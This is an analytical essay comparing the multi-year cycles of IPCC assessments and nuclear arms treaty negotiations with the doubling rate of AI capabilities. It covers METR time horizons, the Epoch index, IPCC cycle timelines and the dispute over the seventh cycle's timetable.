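# Can multi-year scientific assessments and treaty negotiations keep pace with AI progress?

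## How institutional delay and AI progress can be compared

Governments have two long-established ways of dealing together with a technical danger that crosses borders. They can commission a scientific assessment, which is a report in which appointed experts judge all the published evidence on a question, or they can negotiate a treaty on what each of them will do. Both take years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published one report on the physical science of climate in September 2013 and the next in August 2021, nearly eight years later. Several nuclear arms treaties took longer.

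Governments now want scientific assessments and treaties for general-purpose AI, meaning AI models that can do a wide variety of tasks or that developers can adapt to them. The most capable of these models at a given time are usually called frontier AI, and on one widely used measure their ability doubles every four to seven months. A report on them can go out of date while delegates are still approving it. Estimating how far out of date is partly simple arithmetic, but the resulting numbers are harder to interpret because they depend heavily on which measure of AI is used.

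### What the two instruments are for

An assessment involves no new experiments, so its value to a government comes mostly from who endorses it. A minister can dismiss a single study or pick another that suits her better, but this is harder with a report that experts from many countries have debated. Delegations that have accepted such a report can spend less time arguing about the facts and more time deciding what to do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, says its purpose is to document evidence, consensus and disagreement in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel expects this scientific character to make its findings comparable across regions and help them outlast changes of government.

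A treaty lets states accept limits that none would accept alone, because the others accept them too. For this to work, the text has to be precise enough to tell compliance from breach, and the parties usually want some way to check. That precision also dates the treaty, because a limit on a countable object, or on anything above a technical threshold, reflects the technology that existed when the drafters settled the wording.

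The mismatch between the pace of technology and the pace of law is still called the "pacing problem", the name Marchant and Allenby gave it in their 2011 book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem*. They argue that technology is speeding up while the law, if anything, is slowing down, because legislatures deadlock, regulations become rigid, and courts take years to decide a case. As a result, some technologies fall under rules written for earlier ones, and others fall under no rules at all.

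Institutional delay does damage where the content of a rule or finding depends on something that AI progress changes. A law against murder needs no revision when weapons improve, but a law that applies to AI models above a stated size might need it every year. To show that delay is a problem, a comparison of speeds must therefore also identify which parts of an assessment or treaty depend on what is changing.

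### Where the time goes

The first delay comes before an assessment or negotiation formally starts. Governments have to agree that a question exists, who will answer it, who will pay, and what the answer may cover. Official figures tend to leave this time out because they cover only the period from the formal start to the final product.

The next stage is gathering evidence. Authors read, draft and answer reviewers, and in a negotiation technical experts work out what an inspector could count or detect. This stage is long, but new findings can still enter the text, so it makes the result less out of date than its length suggests. After the evidence cut-off, an assessment takes in no new findings. The time between the cut-off and publication is the publication lag, and each week of it makes the evidence a week older when the report appears.

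The delay often includes time for approval. Under line-by-line approval, the procedure the IPCC uses, government delegates agree on every sentence of a report's summary. This takes time, but it also gives the summary most of its political weight, since a government finds it awkward to dispute a sentence that its own delegation accepted. With treaties, approval comes after negotiators finish the text. Governments sign it, parliaments ratify it, and it binds its parties only once it enters into force. The technical definitions in the text age during this process.

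The last delay is the publication interval, the time between one edition of a report and the next on the same subject. For most assessments, this is much longer than the publication lag, and for much of it nobody can update a finding that has become outdated. A treaty has no next edition unless its drafters provided a way to revise it, and without one its definitions keep getting older.

### The age of the newest evidence

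Two of these quantities, the publication interval T and the publication lag g, determine how old the newest evidence in a regularly published report is. That evidence is g months old on the day the report appears and g + T months old just before the next report replaces it. If readers consult the report at an even rate in between, the newest evidence they find is g + T/2 months old on average, and most of the report's evidence is older.

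Suppose, for illustration, that a report's newest evidence is six months old at publication. With a yearly report, the newest published evidence is then between 6 and 18 months old, and 12 on average. With an interval of 95 months, the gap between the IPCC reports of 2013 and 2021, it is between 6 and 101 months old, and 53.5 on average. The six-month lag accounts for half of the average age in the first case and about a ninth in the second. An institution that publishes every year gains as much by cutting one month from its lag as by cutting two months from its interval. For one that publishes every eight years, cutting the lag makes little difference until the interval is shorter.

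Comparing this delay with AI progress also requires a doubling time, d, which is the number of months the quantity being tracked takes to double. Over a delay of L months, that quantity doubles L/d times, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power L/d. The same formula applies to treaties, with L counted from the day the technical definitions were final. If a treaty enters into force five years after that day, the quantity doubles 15 times in between at a doubling time of four months, or between 8 and 9 times at a doubling time of seven months.

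### What doubles, and how fast

Nearly all the doubling times people quote for AI refer to the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025 and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

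A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and mostly have answers that software can check. The human times are for someone skilled who does not know the project, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelance contractor. The 50% success rate is also an average that hides large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

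METR first estimated that AI time horizons doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days (six and a half months). Counted from 2023 it was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161, and counted from 2024 it was 89 days, though METR gives no interval for that figure. The spread therefore comes partly from the starting year and partly from the choice of tasks, since the old set gave 165 days from 2023. Other sources of error seem to matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although the horizons themselves were much less certain.

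The United Nations panel gives a doubling time of four to seven months, and those two values work well enough as the fast and slow cases. They leave out the 89-day estimate, under which every delay would span more doublings. They also fit progress that was measured as it happened. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, could not wait a full year for its next edition. One reason was that the 50% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which is at least 1.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months.

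### Two intervals, two doubling times

The table applies the formula to intervals of 95 and 12 months, leaving out the publication lag. A six-month lag would add 1.5 doublings to each figure if the doubling time is four months, or 0.9 if it is seven.

| Publication interval | Doubling time | Doublings at the average age (T/2) | Doublings over the whole interval | Growth over the whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
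| 95 months | 4 months | 11.9 | 23.8 | about 14 million times |
| 95 months | 7 months | 6.8 | 13.6 | about 12,000 times |
| 12 months | 4 months | 1.5 | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 12 months | 7 months | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.3 times |

The first row shows what would follow if a doubling every four months continued for almost eight years, which nobody has grounds to expect. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. Multiplying 16 hours by fourteen million gives about 226 million hours, or more than 110,000 years of full-time work for one person, and no test contains a task that long. With a doubling time of seven months, the same calculation gives about 97 years of work. Both doubling times are published and defensible, but their results differ by a factor of about two and a half after 12 months and more than a thousandfold after 95 months.

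The record behind the extrapolation is also short. Naam's critical essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) traces the horizon at 80% success from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, or around twelve doublings. Twenty-four doublings would be twice as many as METR has observed on that curve. METR fits an exponential because it describes the past better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and because no slowdown is yet visible from which to estimate a ceiling. These are good reasons to fit an exponential to the existing data, but they provide little evidence about the horizon in 2034.

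AI progress is hard to forecast even one year ahead. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a forecast for the end of 2026, made when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but the forecaster chose a median of 24 in case progress had sped up. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out just two and a half months after the previous record-holder and already measured about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, more than a yearly report misses in the table's fast case.

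One comparison in the table holds whatever the doubling time is. An interval of 95 months spans about eight times as many doublings as an interval of 12 months, because the doubling time cancels out. The arithmetic is therefore reliable for ranking institutions against each other, but it is a very poor way to predict what AI will be able to do by the time the slower one publishes.

### The same delay on another scale

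The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, which are standardised tests for AI models. The best score has risen by roughly 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. At that rate, it rises about 15 points during a 12-month delay and about 30 during a 24-month delay. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold during the first delay and 64-fold during the second. Each extra month of delay therefore adds about the same amount of progress when measured by the index, but more than the month before when measured by the time horizon.

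The index and the horizon measure the same models. Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At fifteen points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months, which is the fast case again. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling of the horizon appears as a straight line on the index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither the straight line nor the doubling is the true picture, because AI capability has no scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. It is hard to see what such a scale would consist of. If Lewis is right, we can say how much AI improved while the panel was writing only for a specified task.

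The measured pace of AI progress depends heavily on the task. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration and found it on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers automatically in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning, the method of training a model by rewarding its successes. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up in the same way. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), went further into these other areas. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of the update's tasks was to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful, so a doubling time cannot be calculated from the number of useful results.

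Data from inside the AI companies show the same pattern, though not all the figures are so low. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in an update of November 2026, estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate doubled in seven months and can double only once more, since it cannot exceed 100%. Naam, adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, puts the horizon for 80% success on real work there at about 16 minutes, and at about nine minutes for Google. The ECI implies a horizon 33 times longer than the 16-minute figure for OpenAI, a difference of about five doublings, or 20 months at the fast rate. Naam's adjustment is open to dispute, but it would have to be badly wrong to explain a gap of that size. Choosing the wrong measure could therefore make an assessment less accurate than publishing it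 a year late would.

The doubling time can also change while a report is in preparation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, scores grow as much during a 12-month delay as they did in 23 months before. The finding concerns a single company, and outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains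 much of it. A panel can plan its next edition without settling the cause, but it needs to know whether the faster rate will last, and there is little evidence on that.

### When the evidence itself is late

Institutions cause all the delays described so far, and could shorten them if they were determined enough. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 describes a difficulty that would remain, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, on weak evidence, their measures may prove useless or needlessly costly, but if they wait for strong evidence, the harm may come first. The United Nations panel adopted the phrase in July 2026 and stressed the second danger, that the evidence may arrive too late to be used. It called the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. Bengio chaired the report and is one of the panel's two co-chairs, so the agreement between them counts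 for less than it would between unconnected bodies.

The pacing problem and the evidence dilemma call for different remedies. A faster committee eases the pacing problem but does not help with the evidence dilemma when the studies do not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues note that people need time to work AI into what they do, that the effects on productivity and revenue then take time to appear, and that researchers need more time to collect and analyse the data. On employment, for example, the United Nations panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, alongside Danish data showing effects close to zero. The panel reads the contrast as a sign that institutions shape the outcome, which may be so, but a labour minister in another country has to wait for a local study to learn which result her country will resemble.

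The formula can include this delay as r, the time between a change in the world and the first sound study of it. When someone reads a regular report, its findings are then on average r + g + T/2 months out of date, and an assessment body controls only g and T. For a new model's score on a coding test, r is measured in weeks; METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one or two. For effects on employment, r can easily be two years. With a delay that long, even a panel that published every day with no lag of its own would be describing the effects of AI systems from six doublings ago at the fast rate, and from between three and four doublings ago at the slow rate.

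## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and its lengthening cycles

The IPCC has more experience than any other organization with the two delays an assessment body controls, the publication lag and the publication interval. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988, and 195 governments are now members. In each cycle, hundreds of unpaid scientists review published research and write three reports, on the physical science of climate, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. A shorter synthesis report then combines the three and closes the cycle.

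### How the IPCC makes a report

A cycle begins when governments elect the Bureau, the group of scientists who will lead the cycle, and decide which reports they want. Experts then meet to draft an outline of each report, a step the IPCC calls scoping. According to an IPCC paper for the panel's session in early 2025, governments must next agree on the scope, the outline, and a work plan with a schedule and budget.

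The Bureau then selects authors from candidates nominated by governments, observer organisations and its own members. For the current cycle, the seventh, it chose 664 of 3,771 candidates, according to MeteoWeb's *Clima, l'IPCC conclude la selezione degli autori per il settimo rapporto* (2025). The authors first write a rough draft for internal use. Outside experts review the next version, experts and governments review the one after that, and governments alone review the final draft. The evidence cut-off falls late in this sequence.

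In the last step, governments approve the summary for policymakers, usually a few dozen pages, line by line. They accept the much longer underlying report as a whole.

The table breaks down the 70 months from the start of the sixth cycle in October 2015 to the publication of its physical-science report on 9 August 2021.

| Stage | End of stage | Months taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of reports, scoping, agreement on outline and timetable | September 2017 | 23 |
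| Nomination and selection of authors | April 2018 | 7 |
| Drafting, up to the first outside review | April 2019 | 13 |
| Expert review, redrafting, review by experts and governments | June 2020 | 13 |
| Redrafting, up to the evidence cut-off | January 2021 | 8 |
| Final draft, last government review, approval, publication | August 2021 | 6 |

The first 30 of the 70 months passed before the report had any authors. Drafting and the two large reviews took another 34. Reviewers submitted 78,007 comments in total, or 333 for each of the report's 234 authors, who had to respond to all of them. The pandemic also extended the second review by about six weeks.

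The report was published just over six months after its evidence cut-off of 31 January 2021. In that time the authors finished the text, governments spent about seven weeks on their last written review, and delegates met online from 26 July to 6 August to approve the summary. Approval is the step for which the IPCC is best known, but dropping it would have saved only 12 days and barely have shortened the 95 months between this report and its predecessor. Saving much time would require shortening the planning stage or the reading and reviewing.

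### Why the cycles grew

The dates in the next table come from Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute over the seventh cycle. The last column gives the time between publication of successive physical-science reports, which matters most to a reader waiting for an update.

| Cycle | Start | Final report | Length in months | Months until governments agreed a timetable | Months since the previous physical-science report |
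|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | Aug 1990 | 21 | 7 | – |
| Second | Feb 1992 | Dec 1995 | 46 | 16 | 64 |
| Third | Sep 1997 | Sep 2001 | 48 | 13 | 61 |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | Nov 2007 | 67 | 20 | 73 |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | Nov 2014 | 79 | 17 | 79 |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | Mar 2023 | 89 | 23 | 95 |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | late 2029 (planned) | about 77 | no agreement after 41 | 80 or 81 (proposed) |

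The IPCC's cycles have lengthened more than the intervals between its reports. Some of the extra length is work that now fills what used to be a gap between cycles. The IPCC paused for 21 months after the second cycle, but it began the seventh four months after the sixth ended. Even so, the wait between physical-science reports grew by more than half between the third cycle and the sixth.

One reason the cycles have lengthened is that there is more literature to assess. The 2013 physical-science report cited about 9,200 publications, while the 2021 report cited more than 14,000 and had slightly fewer authors. Participation has also widened. According to MeteoWeb, the sixth cycle had 721 authors from over 90 countries and the seventh has 664 from 111 countries, with the share from developing countries and economies in transition rising from 44% to 51%. Wider participation adds to the reports'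 standing, but it also means more ministries with small staffs have to review the same drafts.

According to Carbon Brief, IPCC documents attribute the length of the sixth cycle to the pandemic and an unprecedented workload. Besides the main reports, the panel produced three special reports, which drew on the same pool of experts and government reviewers. These two problems may well explain why the sixth cycle was longer than the fifth, since the two would have been about equally long if the panel had finished the synthesis report in the first half of 2022, as it first planned. But the fifth cycle had neither problem and still took nearly four times as long as the first.

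Planning has also slowed, and the growth of the literature can't explain much of the slowdown. In the sixth cycle, governments took 23 months to agree on a timetable, two months longer than the entire first cycle took.

### The dispute over the seventh cycle

The seventh cycle began with better prospects, since the panel had planned only one special report, on cities, and the pandemic was over. *FNs klimapanel stopper ikke opp* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that governments had routinely followed the scientists' advice on earlier timetables. People had expected the decision on this cycle's timetable to take minutes, according to the Reuters story *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). Instead, governments failed to agree at six sessions in a row, in Istanbul (January 2024), Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa (October 2026). They have settled only the date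 of the synthesis report, 2029.

The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review every five years of countries' progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. The first ended in 2023, and the second ends in November 2028 at COP33, the UN climate conference. Delegates at Addis Ababa expanded a handful of proposals to seven, then cut them to four. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the approval dates under each.

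| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical-science report is not in dispute and would appear in the spring of 2028 under every option. Governments have argued for almost three years over the timing of the other two reports, which differs by nine and ten months between options 1 and 3.

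A ten-month difference in approval dates adds little to the age of a climate report's evidence, but it matters here because COP33 falls within those ten months. A mitigation report approved in July 2029 would be too late for the stocktake at COP33, and the next one is not until 2033, although governments could still use the report before then to set national targets.

Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, suspended the Addis Ababa session on 16 October without an agreed timetable or a budget for 2027. He called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting. The session resumed online from 1 to 3 December, and governments agreed on the 2027 budget, so work can continue. But they postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had warned that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before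 the end of 2026, because the competing schedules call for different author meetings and review periods during 2027. Governments have now missed that deadline, and it is unclear how much of the 2028 timetable they can still save.

#### The case for 2028

The countries that want all three reports before COP33 include the European states, most small island states, the Least Developed Countries group and much of Latin America. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports from inside the closed meetings, they are the majority. They mainly argue that an assessment exists to inform decisions, and that the Paris Agreement commits its parties to consider the best available science in the stocktake. The parties to the UN climate convention have also formally invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with the stocktake.

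They can also point to the first stocktake. Bill Hare of the research institute Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors took part in its workshops and pushed back when countries made weak arguments. In his account, this helped establish that national pledges fell far short of the 1.5°C goal and that acting was relatively cheap.

Even with the faster options, most of the evidence would arrive after the technical phase of the second stocktake ends in June 2028. Only the physical-science report would be ready by then. India made this point at Addis Ababa, citing the chair's own paper. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the UN climate secretariat, expects some countries would refuse to consider reports that arrive so late, arguing that they are too long to absorb in time. He still thinks publishing them in 2028 would increase the pressure on governments to agree on something ambitious.

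#### The case for more time

India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have argued most persistently for a later date, often with support from China, South Africa and Algeria. They say a fast cycle favours countries with plenty of scientists and officials. Authors do the work unpaid, on top of their jobs. Researchers in poorer countries find it harder to get into the journals, so an early evidence cut-off shuts out more of their work. Government reviews of different reports would overlap with each other and with the climate negotiations, and in a small ministry the same few people handle them all.

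Skea's answer on the cut-off, reported in Hindustan Times' *IPCC to deliver ‘synthesis’ report only by end of 2029*, was that literature that misses one assessment can go into a later one. That helps little, because a study that arrives a month late could wait seven years. The two sides are closer on review periods than their rhetoric suggests. Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the side that wants a slower timetable, reports that India asked at Lima for eight-week reviews, about as long as experts had for the first draft of the 2021 report. The scientists leading the reports also offered longer review periods at Lima, but the talks still failed.

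Whether the 2028 schedule is "compressed" depends on where one starts counting. Antigua and Barbuda pointed out that a cycle of about six and a half years is in line with the last two. Bomzan counts from the selection of authors in August 2025, which leaves less than three years until the technical phase closes. Counted that way, the slower side has a point, because the sixth cycle's mitigation authors had 48 months between selection and publication, while their successors would have 37 under option 1 and 47 under option 3. Option 1 is also faster than the fifth cycle, Luxembourg's preferred comparison. Counted from the start of the cycle, the mitigation report took 72 months then and would take 62 under option 1.

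But the physical-science authors had 40 months in the sixth cycle, and no proposed schedule gives them more than 33 in the seventh. Saudi Arabia explicitly supports May 2028 for their report. It is hard to see why 33 months should be enough for one group of authors and 37 too few for another.

#### The charge of deliberate delay

Many on the other side think the argument about capacity is a pretext. Tina Stege, climate envoy of the Marshall Islands, called the outcome at Addis Ababa "a shameful play for time", according to The New Indian Express' *UN climate panel fails to agree date for global warming update*. The chair of the Least Developed Countries group spoke of a betrayal of vulnerable developing countries, in a statement quoted in Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* (2026). *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, from the German news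 agency dpa-AFX, gives as a motive that Saudi Arabia, Russia, India and China produce a lot of oil, gas or coal and oppose demands for steeper emission cuts. They want to postpone the reports on adaptation and mitigation, where the questions of money and emission cuts come up.

India replies that its position comes from "profound concerns" about whether scientists in developing countries can take part meaningfully, and it objects to the word "delayed". Kenya, which is not on the news agency's list of fuel producers, makes much the same case. Joyce Kimutai, the climate scientist who represents Kenya at the IPCC, told Reuters that a very quick process would not be inclusive.

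In Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025), Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, said she thought the governments blocking the timeline had genuine concerns about equity in climate modelling and about scientists who had not engaged enough with their proposals. These governments also objected on the grounds of capacity and holidays, but she noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries, which have even less capacity, did not. She suspected that these objections covered for reasons the governments would not give in public.

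If capacity is the real obstacle, support would help more than a later deadline. *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Zambia, with some support from Guinea, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of Congo, argued at Addis Ababa that 2028 was possible with safeguards such as reviews that don't overlap and more support for developing countries. Delegates also discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one. The secretariat estimated that this could raise the cost of completing the cycle by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*, which cites Climate Home News. Governments did not adopt the plan because they had agreed on neither a budget nor a timetable. The plan would have been a good test of how much of the disagreement was about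 capacity.

The authors have so far kept writing despite the deadlock. They had produced rough drafts of all three reports by March 2026, and after Addis Ababa nearly 120 of the 664 signed an open letter promising to carry on. But the lack of a timetable has made planning harder. There is no firm cut-off for evidence, so other researchers don't know when they must finish a study for the IPCC to consider it.

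### Faster climate reports

The IPCC anticipated the mismatch between its cycles and the stocktake. According to Bomzan, in 2017 it considered five-year cycles, ten-year cycles with an update halfway through, and seven-year cycles with special reports timed for the stocktake. The task group that studied these options could not agree on one. Climate science has nonetheless gained several faster publications, some from the IPCC and some from outside it.

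The IPCC's best-known special report is on 1.5°C of warming. In December 2015, the conference that adopted the Paris Agreement invited the panel to write it by 2018. The panel accepted in April 2016, agreed on the outline that October, and approved the summary on 6 October 2018, 34 months after the invitation and 24 after the outline. The evidence cut-off was in mid-May 2018, a little under five months before approval. The report went through the full set of reviews and line-by-line approval, so it has the same standing as a main report. Most of the time saved was in planning. Governments agreed on an outline ten months after the request, whereas the outline of the sixth cycle's physical-science report took 23 months from the start of the cycle. They had a narrow question and a deadline set from outside the panel. However, special reports compete with the main reports for authors and reviewers,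 so a panel that writes several slows down its own cycle.

The *Indicators of Global Climate Change* papers are faster still. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds and about 50 colleagues published the first in June 2023 and have aimed to publish one every year. Each paper recalculates quantities from the IPCC's 2021 report, such as greenhouse gas emissions and human-caused warming, using data up to the end of the previous year and methods as close as possible to the IPCC's. The newest data are thus about six months old at publication.

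The remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a given chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, shows why updating the IPCC's figures between reports is worthwhile. For a 50% chance, the IPCC put the budget at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. Forster and colleagues put it at 250 billion from the start of 2023 and 130 billion from the start of 2025. Emissions over the intervening three years accounted for roughly half of the first drop, and revised estimates accounted for the rest. A minister who relied on the IPCC's figure in early 2023, less than two years after its publication, was using a number twice as high as the updated estimate, even though people regard the field as slow-moving.

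These papers have authority because they are peer-reviewed and their authors know the IPCC's methods firsthand, but no government has approved their text. They can be produced quickly only because the IPCC had already settled what to measure and how. An equivalent for AI would have to settle those questions first, since researchers don't yet agree on what they can infer from a time horizon about work outside programming.

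UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report*, published every year since 2010, compares the emissions that countries have promised with those that would meet the temperature goals. bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece by a long-time IPCC contributor, cites the 2026 edition as projecting 2.6°C of warming this century if countries carry out their pledges in full. The previous edition gave 2.3 to 2.5°C. The piece attributes the rise to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised figures for past emissions. A report on a seven-year cycle could easily miss a change in government policy like the withdrawal.

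UNEP, a UN agency, publishes the gap reports, but governments do not approve them line by line. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that governments still submitted them to the first stocktake, along with work by the International Energy Agency and Oxfam. She sees such reports as a partial substitute if the IPCC is late. Hare worries that without the IPCC's reports, weaker material will also enter the stocktake. Both are probably right, because without a text that everyone has accepted, each delegation can bring the source that suits it.

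### What line-by-line approval buys and costs

In an approval session, delegates go through the summary on a screen, approving each sentence only when nobody objects. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the underlying report doesn't support. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) records that over 650 people from 135 countries registered for the meeting that approved the last synthesis report.

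Approval also gives a report political weight outside the climate talks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30* notes that governments base regulations and national commitments on the assessments, and Reuters reports that court rulings have cited them.

Governments may approve a report and still not act on it, or even welcome it. In December 2018, two months after the panel had approved the special report on 1.5°C, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" the report and wanted it only to "note" it. But because they had already accepted the report's summary, they were left to dispute the conference's wording, which was a much weaker position than disputing the science.

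The obvious drawback is that the negotiated summaries are sometimes vaguer than the evidence. According to Quartz, in March 2023 Saudi Arabia resisted a Finnish suggestion to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, while Norway softened language on cutting emissions. China tried to remove the finding on how far emissions had to fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, though it accepted the same numbers in a chart. The meeting ran two days over. The evidence remains in the full report, where anyone can look it up.

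Sentence-by-sentence approval also causes less visible disputes years earlier, because governments that will have to accept a summary have good reason to care about the outline, the authors and the date. The IPCC decides on the outline and the date by consensus too. After the Hangzhou meeting, Skea told Carbon Brief that the talks over outlines had "some of the quality of an approval session". Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026) reports that by the end of the Bangkok session, governments had not approved even the minutes of three earlier meetings. The small delegations that consensus should protect often suffer most. The Hangzhou meeting ran over by more than 30 hours, and according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*, many small island states and least developed countries had left before the final decisions.

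Consensus works better for settling a report's wording than its due date, because the scientists who wrote a chapter can check its wording against the evidence. A delegate who wants to delete a finding has to convince them. The scientific literature doesn't determine when a report is due, so there is no such check on a request for ten more months, and a few determined governments can hold out for as long as they like.

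This suggests that government approval would delay an AI assessment less than the IPCC's long cycles imply. The International AI Safety Report does not require government approval, but an institution that wanted it would probably add only a few months before publication, and perhaps less with a short summary. That is still a long delay for a yearly report on AI, since the time horizon could go through up to one doubling in those months at the fast rate. A consensus rule that also covers the timetable is a more serious danger, so governments founding such a body would do well to write the publication dates into its founding text, where no single session could reopen them.

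## Nuclear arms talks and the warhead technology that overtook them

An arms negotiation lasts until governments agree or give up. It has no publication date, so its length is even harder to state than that of an IPCC cycle. The table covers seven nuclear treaties. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids them underground as well. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The other four were deals between Washington and Moscow. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, limited long-range missiles and missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a class of ground-launched missiles, and START I and New START cut long-range forces.

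| Treaty | Talks opened | Signed | In force | Months of talks | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| NPT | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 34 | 20 |
| SALT I | Nov 1969 | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 |
| INF | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 72 | 6 |
| START I | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 109 | 40 |
| CTBT | Jan 1994 | Sep 1996 | not in force | 32 | – |
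| New START | May 2009 | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | 11 | 10 |

Other starting dates are just as defensible. The test ban talks opened in Geneva in October 1958, but the round that produced the treaty began in Moscow on 15 July 1963, and negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, according to EBSCO's *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Signed*. Depending on which start is used, the treaty took 57 months or ten days. The CTBT took 32 months from the start of its own talks and nearly 38 years from the 1958 conference, which had also set out to ban all tests. The INF figure falls from 72 months to 33 if the count starts in March 1985, when talks resumed after a Soviet walkout. The NPT had no clear opening session, so the table counts from the first American draft.

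The short count measures how fast diplomats can draft once they have instructions to settle, while the long count measures how long a danger goes without limits and so should also include the wait for entry into force. START I took 40 months to enter into force because the Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it, leaving nuclear weapons in three new states besides Russia. The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them, including the United States, never have.

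### One missile, several targets

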